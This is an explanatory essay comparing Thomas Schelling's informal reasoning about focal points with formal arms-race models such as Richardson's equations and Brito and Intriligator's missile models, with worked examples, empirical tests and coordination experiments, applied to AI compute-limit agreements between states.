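# Schelling's informal strategic reasoning and formal race models as guides to AI governance

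## What are the two ways of reasoning about a race?

In an arms race or a technology race, each side sets its pace partly in response to the other's. Scholars analyse races in two main ways. Informal strategic reasoning uses examples, analogies and small tables of payoffs, without a complete mathematical model. In formal modelling, the modeller specifies the players and their options, payoffs and information mathematically, then derives the outcome. Cold War theorists applied both to nuclear weapons, and researchers now apply both to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and states compete to train the most capable systems.

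Suppose two rival states would each accept a limit on the size of AI training runs if the other kept to it too. The limit would be a compute threshold, meaning a maximum number of computing operations that can go into training a model, and the states must agree on the number. No court can enforce the agreement, so it will hold only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. One adviser writes a memorandum in plain words recommending a round number that both governments already know, arguing that each will expect the other to treat it as the limit. Another adviser uses a system of equations in which each state's pace depends on its rival's pace, the prize for finishing ahead and the risk of an accident, and solves it for limits that neither state would gain by breaking. Unlike the memorandum, the equations include a measure of how strong the temptation to cheat is, but someone had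 to choose its value, and such a system can have more than one solution.

The memorandum is written in the manner of Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist. According to the Nobel Prize's *Thomas C. Schelling*, he received his doctorate from Harvard in 1948, worked for the Marshall Plan in Europe and for the White House between 1948 and 1953, and shared the 2005 prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as bargaining. The rivals want different things, but both lose if they wreck each other, and each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. He suggested calling the subject "the theory of precarious partnership". To understand threats between states, he studied parents and children, drivers competing for the right of way, and racketeers, because a principle that is hard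 to see in the detail of world affairs is often clear in a simpler setting. Gangs, like states, have no court to enforce their bargains, and they also use limited war, disarmament and retaliation.

The Schelling tradition is the informal strategic reasoning found in Schelling's own books and those of later writers. The analyst assumes that both sides calculate, finds a familiar case with the same structure, asks what each side expects the other to expect, and applies the answer to the hard case. The tradition's best-known idea is the focal point, an outcome that players converge on because it stands out to all of them.

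### A game with two equilibria

Both advisers rely on the idea of a game. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, a survey of such methods in international politics, uses the word for any situation in which the outcome depends on more than one actor's choices, however deadly the stakes. The actors are called players. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and a payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of choices.

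In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) works through a game known as the stag hunt. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to be friendly or aggressive. In each cell the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
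| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

In the case of the two states and their ceiling, "friendly" would mean keeping to the ceiling and "aggressive" would mean training past it. If player 1 expects player 2 to be friendly, its better reply is to be friendly, which yields a payoff of 50 rather than 40. If it expects player 2 to be aggressive, its better reply is to be aggressive, which yields 20 rather than 0. The same payoffs apply to player 2.

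A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria, although mutual aggression leaves both players worse off. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random. If player 2 is friendly with probability p, player 1's expected payoff is 50p from being friendly and 40p + 20(1 − p) from being aggressive. The two are equal when p = 2/3, so player 1 then has no reason to prefer either choice. If each player is friendly with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing. Each then has an expected payoff of about 33, and in four cases out of nine one player is friendly and the other aggressive.

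The same 2/3 is also a threshold of trust. A player who thinks its rival is less than 2/3 likely to be friendly does better by being aggressive, even though it would much prefer the friendly outcome. Two players who both want the friendly outcome can therefore both choose aggression if each doubts the other enough.

An analyst has a strong reason to predict the Nash equilibrium when a game has only one. If everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would want to depart from it, so the prediction would fail. When a game has several equilibria, this argument rules out only the combinations of choices that are not equilibria. Predicting which equilibrium will occur is called the problem of equilibrium selection, and the payoffs in the stag hunt do not solve it.

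Myerson rejects the general rule, which some economists have wanted, that sensible players will pick the outcome both prefer. A theory with that rule could not explain societies that are stuck in a worse outcome. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs each day to play this game. Custom leads everyone to expect friendliness on one island and aggression on the other. The two peoples are equally rational and want the same things, but the island where people expect aggression is poor. If a single reformer there behaves as people do on the rich island, his payoff falls from 20 to 0. The poor island can improve only if everybody's expectations change, and that takes someone whom the islanders accept as a leader.

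States may be in the position of the poor island. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), the game theorist Barry O'Neill recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in 1978 to describe two governments that must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Most game theorists at the time had never heard of the game or thought it trivial because one equilibrium is ideal for both players. O'Neill comments that governments "apparently" end up at the poor equilibrium, each fearing that the other will arm. He cites no count of cases, so this is better read as an informed impression than as a finding.

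In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the most ambitious attempt to settle equilibrium selection by mathematics, a theory meant to pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling had already objected to the idea behind it in 1960. As Myerson summarises the objection, any theorist could regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. The rule would then work because people expected one another to follow it, and a different rule might work as well if it were as widely accepted.

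Some games have only one equilibrium, so changing the players' expectations cannot move them to a better one. In another of Myerson's tables, mutual friendliness gives each player 30, and a player who is aggressive against a friendly one gets 50. The friendly player in that case still gets 0, and mutual aggression still gives each player 20. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Aggression is now the better reply whatever the other player does, so mutual aggression is the only equilibrium of a single round. An adviser who recommends a memorable ceiling is assuming that the rivals are in something like a stag hunt. If they are in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both will break the ceiling wherever it is set.

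### Where the numbers come from

Which of these games two rivals are playing depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The payoffs are parameters, meaning numbers that the modeller sets before solving the model. In the stag hunt, suppose T is the payoff to a player who is aggressive against a friendly rival, and the other payoffs stay fixed. Being friendly is then worthwhile only if a player thinks the probability that the other will be friendly is at least p = 20/(70 − T). At Myerson's value of T = 40, p is 2/3. It is 1/2 if T is 30 and 80 per cent if T is 45. Once T passes 50, no degree of trust is enough and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. We can explain in words that temptation makes trust harder, and if we know T, we can use the formula to calculate how much harder.

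One way to find such a number is to estimate it statistically from observed behaviour. A researcher with forty years of two countries' arms budgets can estimate how much one country's spending rises when the other's does. Another way is to calibrate it, which means choosing the number so that the model matches selected facts, targets or expert judgements. For example, a modeller might set the chance of catastrophe in an AI race to the median answer in a survey of experts.

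Estimated and calibrated numbers deserve different degrees of trust. An estimate comes with a margin of error, and the data may contradict the model. A calibrated model matches its targets because the modeller made it match them, so the match is no evidence that the model is right. Some economists regard calibration as a more orderly back-of-the-envelope calculation, while others see it as a way to run experiments on a model that everyone knows is a simplification.

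Many numbers in formal models have neither origin. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a monitored pause in AI development remains possible between a leading and a following country. Its worked example sets the leader's window for responding at 12 months and the payoff without an agreement at 1. The notes to its results describe national utilities and monitoring costs as "chosen game inputs, not estimates". Such a model can show how a conclusion follows from its inputs, but whether the conclusion holds for any two actual countries depends on whether the inputs are accurate for them.

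### Degrees of formality

Plenty of work falls between informal strategic reasoning and formal modeling. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, a critique of formal methods in security studies, describes three levels of game theory that O'Neill had proposed. Proto-game theory uses formal ideas as a convenient vocabulary or a useful analogy. In low game theory, the analyst solves a specific game to understand a particular kind of interaction. High game theory consists of general proofs about whole classes of games.

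Walt counts Jervis's 1978 paper as proto-game theory, the lowest level, even though it contains a payoff table, because he reserves the term "formal theory" for work that builds a specific mathematical model of a real situation and uses mathematics to find its equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection belongs to high game theory. The economists who model AI races mostly do low game theory, in which they specify one game and solve it. *Agreements Have a Clock* does the same.

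Schelling moved between the proto- and low levels, sometimes within one book. His comparisons with children and gangsters are proto-game theory. His chapter on surprise attack contains a solved model with the payoff pattern of a stag hunt. Two armed rivals each get 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Schelling then added a parameter P for each side, the probability that it attacks when it should not, for example because its leaders are irrational or someone makes a mistake. He wanted to know whether small fears on each side would reinforce each other and grow.

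In the model, both sides switch abruptly from peace to attack when P reaches 1 minus the payoff for striking alone, which here is 0.5. When P is 0.2 for both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 against a rival that also means to hold back, while attacking is worth 0.4, so peace survives. When P is 0.8 for both, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. If just one side is that unreliable, the other attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable side, foreseeing this, attacks too. Schelling began with an intuition of spiralling fear and needed the algebra to reach this sharper result. He also had to assume that two players who can both see that peace is best for each of them will choose it. He called this a fairly modest demand on their rationality, though he granted that it was questionable where peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. The assumption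 fails in Myerson's case of the poor island.

Specialists describe Schelling's use of formal methods differently. Myerson finds that Schelling analysed many games in the book by locating their Nash equilibria. O'Neill says the surprise-attack model was apparently the first published non-trivial application of game theory to international strategy, but he describes Schelling's small tables as elementary and notes that Schelling calculated no equilibria in his work on the credibility of threats. These judgements are compatible because they concern different chapters. Walt puts Schelling in a "first wave" of theorists who used simple formal illustrations with little emphasis on mathematical rigour, and contrasts them with a later wave who emphasised it heavily.

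Even this much mathematics was unusual among the strategists of Schelling's day. O'Neill argues that the common belief that game theory shaped American nuclear strategy is a myth. He cites Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a strategic studies centre. Brennan estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, and that the pages discussing concepts from game theory could be counted on one hand.

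Lewis Fry Richardson's arms race equations are harder to place on the scale. They are fully mathematical, with each side's arms growing in response to its rival's and shrinking under the burden of its own. But they describe only how the two sides react, not what either would gain by reacting differently, so strictly speaking they are not a game. Later theorists turned them into one by giving each side a goal to pursue over time.

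Schelling did not object to Richardson's kind of work. He called a long essay on it by the mathematician Anatol Rapoport "magnificent", and in his 1980 preface he recalled that a journal editor had made him replace a few payoff tables with a slightly tortured description in words, so as not to frighten readers. But he opposed treating strategy as "solely a branch of mathematics", because he thought deduction could not settle some questions. Rivals with some shared and some opposed interests often have to coordinate by taking hints from each other, and an analyst working alone cannot derive which hints they will take, any more than he can prove that a joke is funny. "It takes at least two people to test that", Schelling wrote. On this view, an analyst cannot deduce from the payoffs whether two governments would both recognise a given number of computing operations as the obvious place to stop,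 because the answer depends on facts about those governments.

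## What did fully specified arms race models claim, and how did they fare against the data?

Scholars have worked with arms race equations for about a century, long enough to judge them by their results. The best-known pair came from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a physicist and Quaker who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). The equations captured a common view of how that war had started. Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war.

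### Richardson's equations

Let x be the level of arms of country A and y that of country B. Richardson wrote the change in each over time, t, as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms, k and l, give the speed at which each country adds arms for every unit its rival holds. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much a country's own arsenal slows further growth, for example through its cost. The grievance terms, g and h, are constant pressures that would make a country arm even against a rival with no weapons. Governments have sometimes followed rules of this kind. Before 1914, for example, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

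The race is in equilibrium when neither level is changing. Setting both rates to zero and solving gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Whether the two countries would ever settle there depends on how strongly each reacts to the other's arms. Suppose A adds one unit of arms and keeps it. B's arms then settle l/b units higher, and A responds by adding a further (k/a) × (l/b) units. If that product is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the reactions die out, but if it is above 1, each round is larger.

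The algebra gives the same condition. Write u and v for the distances of x and y from their equilibrium values. The grievances cancel, which leaves du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. The solutions are sums of terms that grow or shrink at the rates

λ = ½ [−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

The distances shrink only if both rates are negative, which requires a + b to be larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves ab > kl, so the race settles if fatigue outweighs reaction. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2016), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, derive this condition in the same way with different symbols. If kl is larger than ab and the grievances are positive, the formula for the equilibrium gives negative arms levels, so no real balance exists and both arsenals grow without limit.

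The stability condition does not include the grievances. In this model, two governments that settle part of their quarrel will therefore lower the level at which a stable race stops growing, but they will not stop a runaway race. Stopping a runaway race requires weaker reactions or greater fatigue.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the exact strength of the reactions. Take two identical countries with a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, and let k = l. Each country's equilibrium is then 10/(2 − k). If both start with no arms, they always hold equal amounts, and the two equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − 2)x + 10. Measuring time in years gives these levels for each country:

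| Reaction (k = l) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 9.1 | 31.6 | 43.2 | 49.1 | 50 |
| 1.9 | 9.5 | 39.3 | 63.2 | 86.5 | 100 |
| 2.1 | 10.5 | 64.9 | 171.8 | 638.9 | none |

Raising the reaction term from 1.8 to 1.9, an increase of under 6 per cent, doubles the equilibrium. At 2.1 the race never levels off. An analyst who estimated the term at 1.95, with a margin of error of 0.1 either way, could not tell a government whether the race would level off at 67 or grow without limit. Early data would help little, because after one year the three races differ by about one and a half units, which ordinary errors in military statistics could easily hide.

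Smith points out that every pair in a group of three countries can be stable while the three together are not. Suppose each country has a fatigue term of 2 and reacts to each rival with strength 1.2. Any two alone would settle at stable arms levels, because 2 × 2 exceeds 1.2 × 1.2. With all three, each country's combined reaction to its rivals is 2.4, which exceeds its fatigue term of 2, so they arm without limit.

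Stability here means only that arms levels settle, not that war is unlikely. Richardson suggested that runaway growth in arms could lead to war, although Smith remarks that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. The equations do not represent a decision to attack, and Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### A race between countries that calculate

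The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator put the calculation in. Their countries choose how many missiles to build by working out how a nuclear war would go. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, start from a basic model of such a war in which M₁ and M₂ are the two missile stocks and N₁ is the number of casualties in country 1:

dM₁/dt = −α₁M₁ − α₂β₂M₂f

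dN₁/dt = α₂(1 − β₂)M₂v

Here α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which the two countries fire their missiles, and β₂ is the share of country 2's missiles aimed at country 1's missiles rather than its cities. Each missile aimed at missiles destroys f of them, and each one aimed at a city causes v casualties. Country 1 loses missiles when it fires them and when country 2's missiles destroy them. A matching pair of equations covers country 2.

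Military planners on each side choose the targets and rate of fire that lead to the best result at the end of the war, counting casualties and surviving missiles on both sides. The best plans switch abruptly between extremes. A country that attacks both missiles and cities begins with the enemy's missiles and later switches to cities. The 1974 paper adds the flight time of missiles and uncertainty about which launch sites are already empty, and proves that a country starting the war would make this switch only once. As the war goes on, more of the enemy's sites have probably fired, so a warhead aimed at one is worth less.

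The best war plan for each pair of arsenals gives political leaders a measure of how well defended they are. They then divide national income between consumption and weapons to maximise their country's welfare over time. Each country's arms equation is derived from this optimisation, whereas Richardson simply assumed one. Under suitable assumptions, including diminishing returns from extra weapons, an equilibrium exists. It is stable if leaders in both countries, though they plan carefully for war, are short-sighted about the arms race and treat the rival's present stock as fixed. If they instead use current trends to predict the rival's future stock and plan accordingly, the authors say, its stability is in question.

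Ten years later, the pair drew their most controversial conclusion. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) argued that an arms race can lead to peace as well as to war, and that a "disarming race" can lead to war as well as to peace, depending on where the two arsenals start and finish. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, explain the reasoning with a chart that shows one country's missiles on each axis. A country attacks if its first strike would leave the enemy too few missiles to inflict unacceptable casualties in return. It deters an attack if enough of its own missiles would survive a first strike to inflict such casualties. Neither side can strike safely in the region of the chart where both arsenals are large, which Intriligator and Brito called the cone of mutual deterrence. At least one side gains by striking first in the region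 of initiation, near the origin, where both arsenals are small.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, two countries have equal arsenals, and each missile aimed at the enemy's missiles destroys half a missile on average. A country is deterred if at least 100 enemy missiles would survive its strike, and it attacks if fewer than 50 would. With 80 missiles each, only 40 would survive, so both countries have a reason to strike first. This is the fear of surprise attack that Schelling had modelled. With 300 each, 150 would survive and neither attacks. A build-up from 80 to 300 therefore makes war less likely, and a treaty reversing it would make war more likely. Complete disarmament would be safe in this model because nobody could attack, but the first steps up from zero would be dangerous.

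Deterrence depends on how equal the arsenals are as well as how large. If one country has 400 missiles and the other 200, the first can destroy the other's entire force and attack without fear of retaliation. Accuracy also matters. If each missile destroyed 0.9 of an enemy missile and each country had 300, only 30 would survive an attack, and each country would need 1,000 for 100 to survive. If each missile destroyed one or more, equal arsenals of any size would fail to deter. Intriligator and Brito therefore distinguished a race in quality from a race in numbers, and found that a race in quality can make a crisis less stable.

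Zagare and Kilgour, who criticise this whole school of deterrence theory, list the advice its members drew from such reasoning. Many opposed missile defences and more accurate missiles. They considered accidental war the gravest danger, because they believed no rational leader would start a nuclear war on purpose. Some, including Intriligator and Brito, also argued that letting selected countries acquire nuclear weapons could help keep the peace.

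The model requires strong assumptions. Both states must be rational and know roughly what a war would cost. Above all, as Zagare and Kilgour emphasise, each state must want to attack and refrain only because of the cost. Two lightly armed neighbours with no quarrel would therefore still fall in the region of initiation. These assumptions are also awkward for the school's position on proliferation. Its members did not want weapons to spread to "crazy states", but their theory assumes that all states are rational and have similar motives.

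Mayer criticized the model more directly in *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986). He argued that its results depend on questionable assumptions about when leaders would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like, and he built two sets of alternatives. In most of these, arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Near-complete disarmament was still dangerous if security meant the ability to inflict painful retaliation, but mutual cuts to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and might well lower it. In at least one of his models, mutual deterrence might not be possible at any level of arms.

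The dispute left policymakers with two rigorous but conflicting answers about whether deep cuts were safe. The mathematics made clear which assumptions about leaders separated the models. Nobody has data on missile wars, so anyone choosing between the models had to judge which of those assumptions were more believable.

### Testing the equations on military spending

Richardson's equations concern quantities that governments publish, so researchers could test them. Richardson himself tested them on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Their spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, as the equations predict when kl exceeds ab, and he took this as support. He also noted that other conflicts had begun without an arms race.

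This was thin evidence, since seven years give few observations. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, found Richardson's methods crude and some of his inferences questionable or wrong. Rattinger also warned against being impressed by a close fit to a short series. With six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99 per cent of the variation for its fit to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

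Better statistics would not have solved the identification problem, which is that different models can predict exactly the same observations, so the observations cannot show which model is right. In the runaway example above, where k = l = 2.1, each country's arms follow dx/dt = 0.1x + 10. Two countries that ignored each other completely would follow the same equation if the arms industry and its political allies in each country pushed the arsenal to grow by 10 per cent a year, plus a constant addition of 10. Exponential growth can also appear when both countries are responding to a third.

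The difference would matter a great deal to a government considering restraint. Suppose each country has 100 units and one gives up all its arms. The other country's arms immediately start falling at a rate of 190 units a year if the race is driven by reaction, but keep rising at 20 a year if it is driven from within. Some scholars believed the second explanation was closer to the truth. Smith cites the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who thought the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and explained weapons programmes mainly by domestic pressures.

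To estimate the equations directly, later researchers had to turn continuous equations into yearly ones, choose how many past years to include and add random errors. Last year's spending is usually a very strong predictor of this year's, which makes the rival's contribution hard to isolate. Random errors that persist from year to year also bias the estimates. Suppose that half of any change in a country's spending carries over to the next year, and that half of any random error does too. A formula that Rattinger gives implies that the standard method will estimate the carry-over in spending as 0.8 instead of 0.5, however many years of data the researcher collects. He also found no studies of how well the standard method worked on short series from a runaway process, the kind of race that worried Richardson.

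Aboughoushe (1992), in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, reports that most quantitative studies attributed American and Soviet arms acquisitions during the Cold War overwhelmingly to domestic forces. He found this perplexing, since two countries trying to maintain a nuclear balance ought to react to each other, and he thought the models left too much out. Using his own model, which combined game theory, gradual adjustment towards a desired stock of weapons and rational expectations, he found interaction over warheads on submarines between 1972 and 1987, and a strong but lopsided interaction over warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles between 1960 and 1971. He found no interaction over the two countries' total strategic warheads between 1967 and 1984.

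Aboughoushe's explanation is reasonable, because a navy that worries about submarines may not care about the total. But his results also show that the answer depends heavily on what one counts and over which years. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, similarly describe the literature's evidence on the superpower race as ambiguous and very dependent on how the researcher specifies the model. Numerous studies of Greece and Turkey, another pair of obvious rivals, had not produced clear evidence of a race either.

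India and Pakistan provided the best evidence for Richardson's model. Smith reports that their military spending, measured in constant dollars, showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. After 1997 the relation seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Even the earlier pattern is open to dispute, because Dunne and colleagues mention a 1994 study by Oren that accounted for the level of hostility between the two countries and found that the apparent race disappeared.

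The timing suggests that nuclear weapons changed the relation, although a single break cannot prove it. The two countries' aims had also diverged. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of their missile programmes (2012) found that Pakistan was building systems to deter conventional attack by India, while India was mainly strengthening its deterrent against China. Richardson's two equations can account for China only through the constant grievance term. Bluth and Lee (2019), in *The conventional arms race between India and Pakistan*, describe even the conventional contest as a game with "only one side in full force". The equations stopped working soon after 1997, when a forecaster who had fitted them to 35 years of data would have had good reason to trust them.

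Researchers have also pooled data from many countries, which gives them more observations but assumes that rivals everywhere react in similar ways. Dunne and colleagues studied up to 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. Richardson's model predicts that a country's military spending will rise with that of its rivals, but the estimated effect, though positive, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Spending by a wider group of neighbours and regional powers, friendly and hostile together, had a clear effect. The researchers concluded that military spending may depend on the whole relationship between two hostile countries, and on others in the region, rather than on simple action and reaction.

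Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, offer a general explanation for these results. Theory gives little reason to expect the parameters of an arms race to stay constant, and they find that the empirical literature largely confirms that they do not. Smith concludes, as he says most surveys do, that there is limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. This is a serious defect because, as the worked example shows, small changes in k can turn a stable race into a runaway one. A forecaster therefore needs to know k accurately and needs it to stay steady.

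Beckmann and colleagues tested the equations with x and y standing for aggressiveness instead of arms, following a version by the economist Kenneth Boulding. They used a database of reported events from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. One important prediction failed there too, and they concluded that the equations are of limited use for modelling how a conflict escalates.

### Why the tests settled so little

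The model survived this record partly because Richardson never specified exactly what his symbols measured. Researchers have used military budgets, budgets as a share of national income, warships and warheads for x and y. The fatigue term could represent exhaustion, as Richardson intended, but it could equally represent the speed at which a country adjusts to the arsenal it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation would look the same. Researchers who do not know what a parameter represents can hardly tell whether their estimate of it is sensible.

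This vagueness allows specification search, in which a researcher tries one version of a model after another until the result looks right. Four measures of arms, three ways of including past years, three sample periods and two sets of control variables make 72 versions. Even if the two countries did not react to each other, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would on average show a significant reaction in three or four of them. The researcher may honestly believe that one of those is the correct specification, but if he publishes only that one, readers cannot know about the rest.

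The same freedom protects the model from refutation. Any test of Richardson's equations also tests the choices made in applying them, such as the exchange rate used to compare two budgets, so a researcher can always blame a disappointing result on one of those choices. Some researchers have responded by demanding a sharper theory, as people in most other fields would. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) begins by complaining that various specifications and data sets have yielded little in favour of a clear-cut arms race, but it then applies another specification.

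Smith defends Richardson's equations on the grounds that many economists never took them so literally. These economists treat the equations like supply and demand curves, as a way of organising thought about how two forces interact. Supply and demand curves remain useful even though no single pair holds for every market and period. Similarly, an analyst who uses Richardson's equations has to ask who is reacting to whom, over what period, and what holds each side back.

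Economists also face an identification problem with markets, because price and quantity alone do not reveal either the supply curve or the demand curve. They can sometimes solve it by finding an event, such as bad weather for a crop, that shifts supply but not demand. An arms race researcher would need an event that changed one country's arsenal for reasons unrelated to its rival. Such events are hard to find, so there is less reason to trust the arms race equations than supply and demand.

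Smith allows that arms races may not follow general laws, because they result from particular decisions at particular times. He contrasts them with the size and frequency of wars, where other researchers have widely replicated the patterns Richardson found. If arms races follow no such laws, the equations are mainly useful for raising good questions, which Schelling's examples also do with less mathematics. But according to Smith, the equations have motivated far more empirical work than game theory, where authors tend to illustrate their mathematics with historical examples rather than test it. Researchers know the weaknesses of Richardson's model so well because they could test it.

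### When there is more than one equilibrium

In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) eventually proposed abandoning the Richardson model, for a reason unrelated to how well it fit the data. They argued that modern weapons depend more and more on information, electronics and software. Such weapons bring increasing returns to scale, so doubling the resources used to produce them more than doubles the output. Richardson's model implicitly assumes constant or diminishing returns, and because its equations are linear, it normally has only one equilibrium. With increasing returns there can be several stable equilibria, and both countries may be better off at one with fewer arms.

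A change to the earlier example shows what this would mean for arms control. The fatigue term stays at 2 and the grievance at 10, but the strength of the reaction now varies. Each country reacts with strength 1 while its rival has fewer than 20 units. Between 20 and 60 units, large-scale production makes extra weapons cheap, and the reaction to each further unit rises to 4. Beyond 60, the factories are at full capacity and the reaction grows no further. Two identical countries now have stable equilibria at 10 units each and at 95 units each, with a tipping point at 25. If both start below 25, they settle at 10, and if both start above it, they settle at 95.

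These numbers are invented, and Brito and Intriligator's own model is richer, but the consequence for a treaty is general. Suppose the two countries are at 95 and agree to cut to 40. They will climb back to 95 as soon as enforcement lapses. If they cut to 20, they will continue down to 10 without any enforcement. When there are several equilibria, one successful agreement can therefore change the level permanently. In Richardson's linear model, a temporary cut has no lasting effect, because the countries always return to the same equilibrium or resume the same runaway race.

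The added realism makes prediction harder. A model with one stable equilibrium predicts the outcome from its parameters alone, though those parameters may be unreliable. In the revised example, someone who knows every parameter exactly still cannot say whether the countries will end up at 10 or at 95 without knowing where they start. If leaders also choose their arms by forecasting what the rival will do, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, which Schelling thought no analyst could solve from the payoffs.

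## How well have Schelling's ideas held up?

If the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium two rivals will reach, researchers have to observe how people play. Schelling accepted this, and Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, quotes his 1960 complaint that game theory was "badly underdeveloped from the experimental side". His own evidence was informal, such as a survey that asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, to which many answered the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Economists have since run controlled experiments, and the Cold War provides some cases. Researchers can therefore test his ideas as they tested Richardson's equations, by asking whether the ideas fit the evidence and whether the evidence could have contradicted them.

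### When both players want the same thing

The simplest test of a focal point is a pure coordination game, in which two players win if they choose the same option and do not care which option it is. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave people a questionnaire with items such as "name a year" and "name a city in England". The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes the results. Many of those who simply gave the first answer that came to mind wrote their year of birth or their home town. Most of those who were paid if they matched an anonymous partner wrote London and 1990, which was then the current year.

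The difference between the two groups supports Schelling's account. People think most easily of their own year of birth, but a stranger is unlikely to share it, so a player who wants to match looks for an answer the other player will also expect.

Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using fixed lists of options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on a scale where random choice scores 1. In Nottingham, people scored 1.20 when they picked whatever they liked and 2.18 when they tried to coordinate. On a list of five options, a score of 2.18 means two people match 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

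Mehta, Starmer and Sugden themselves warned that explaining such results by salience may be only rationalisation after the event. Once most people have written London, anyone can explain why London stood out. Later experimenters reduced this danger by choosing a label in advance and changing only that. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) explain in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* that labels make no difference to a game in standard theory, so if a new label changes what people do, they must be using it to coordinate.

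### When the players want different things

Rivals usually care which outcome they agree on, as in the game economists call the battle of the sexes. It has two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one, but both would accept either rather than fail to agree.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether labels still help players coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. Players chose between two options labelled X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The experimenters then raised one player's payoff under X and the other player's under Y. The matching rate fell to 38 per cent when the higher payoff was $5.10, 46 per cent when it was $6 and 47 per cent when it was $10. Players tossing coins would have matched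 50 per cent of the time.

Another benchmark is the equilibrium in which players choose at random. If L is the higher payoff, each player chooses its own favourite with probability L/(L + 5), and the two match with probability 10L/(L + 5)². The probability of matching is almost 50 per cent when L is $5.10 or $6, and 44 per cent when L is $10. Compared with this benchmark, the label did not help players match in the first two games and helped very little in the third.

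Crawford and colleagues found the same pattern with a more vivid label. They asked people to imagine a game in which they and a University of Chicago student each went to one of two Chicago skyscrapers. When the payoffs were equal, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, which implies that 82 per cent of pairs would match. When the payoffs differed very slightly, only 60 per cent of 99 people chose it.

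Governments have much more at stake than players in an experiment, so they might try harder to coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger sums improved coordination on the labelled option when the payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when the players' interests differed. However, the largest stakes were only three times the original ones, and far lower than those in a decision about war.

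X and Y may also be weaker cues than a river or a border. In 2013 Isoni and three co-authors designed a game with a stronger cue. Two players each have a base on a nine-by-nine grid, with discs worth money scattered between them. Each player privately claims discs, and if both claim the same disc, neither earns anything. Some layouts suggest an obvious rule, "take the disc nearer your base", and others don't. The table shows the share of the available money that players secured in games with two discs.

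| Value of the two discs | Nearness offers a rule | Nearness offers no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The rule made a difference of about 38 percentage points when the discs were equal in value, 16 when they were worth 6 and 5, and 6 when they were worth 8 and 3. At 10 and 1, the difference was not statistically significant. A cue that resembles a real boundary can therefore still have an effect when the conflict of interest is mild, but the effect shrinks as the conflict grows.

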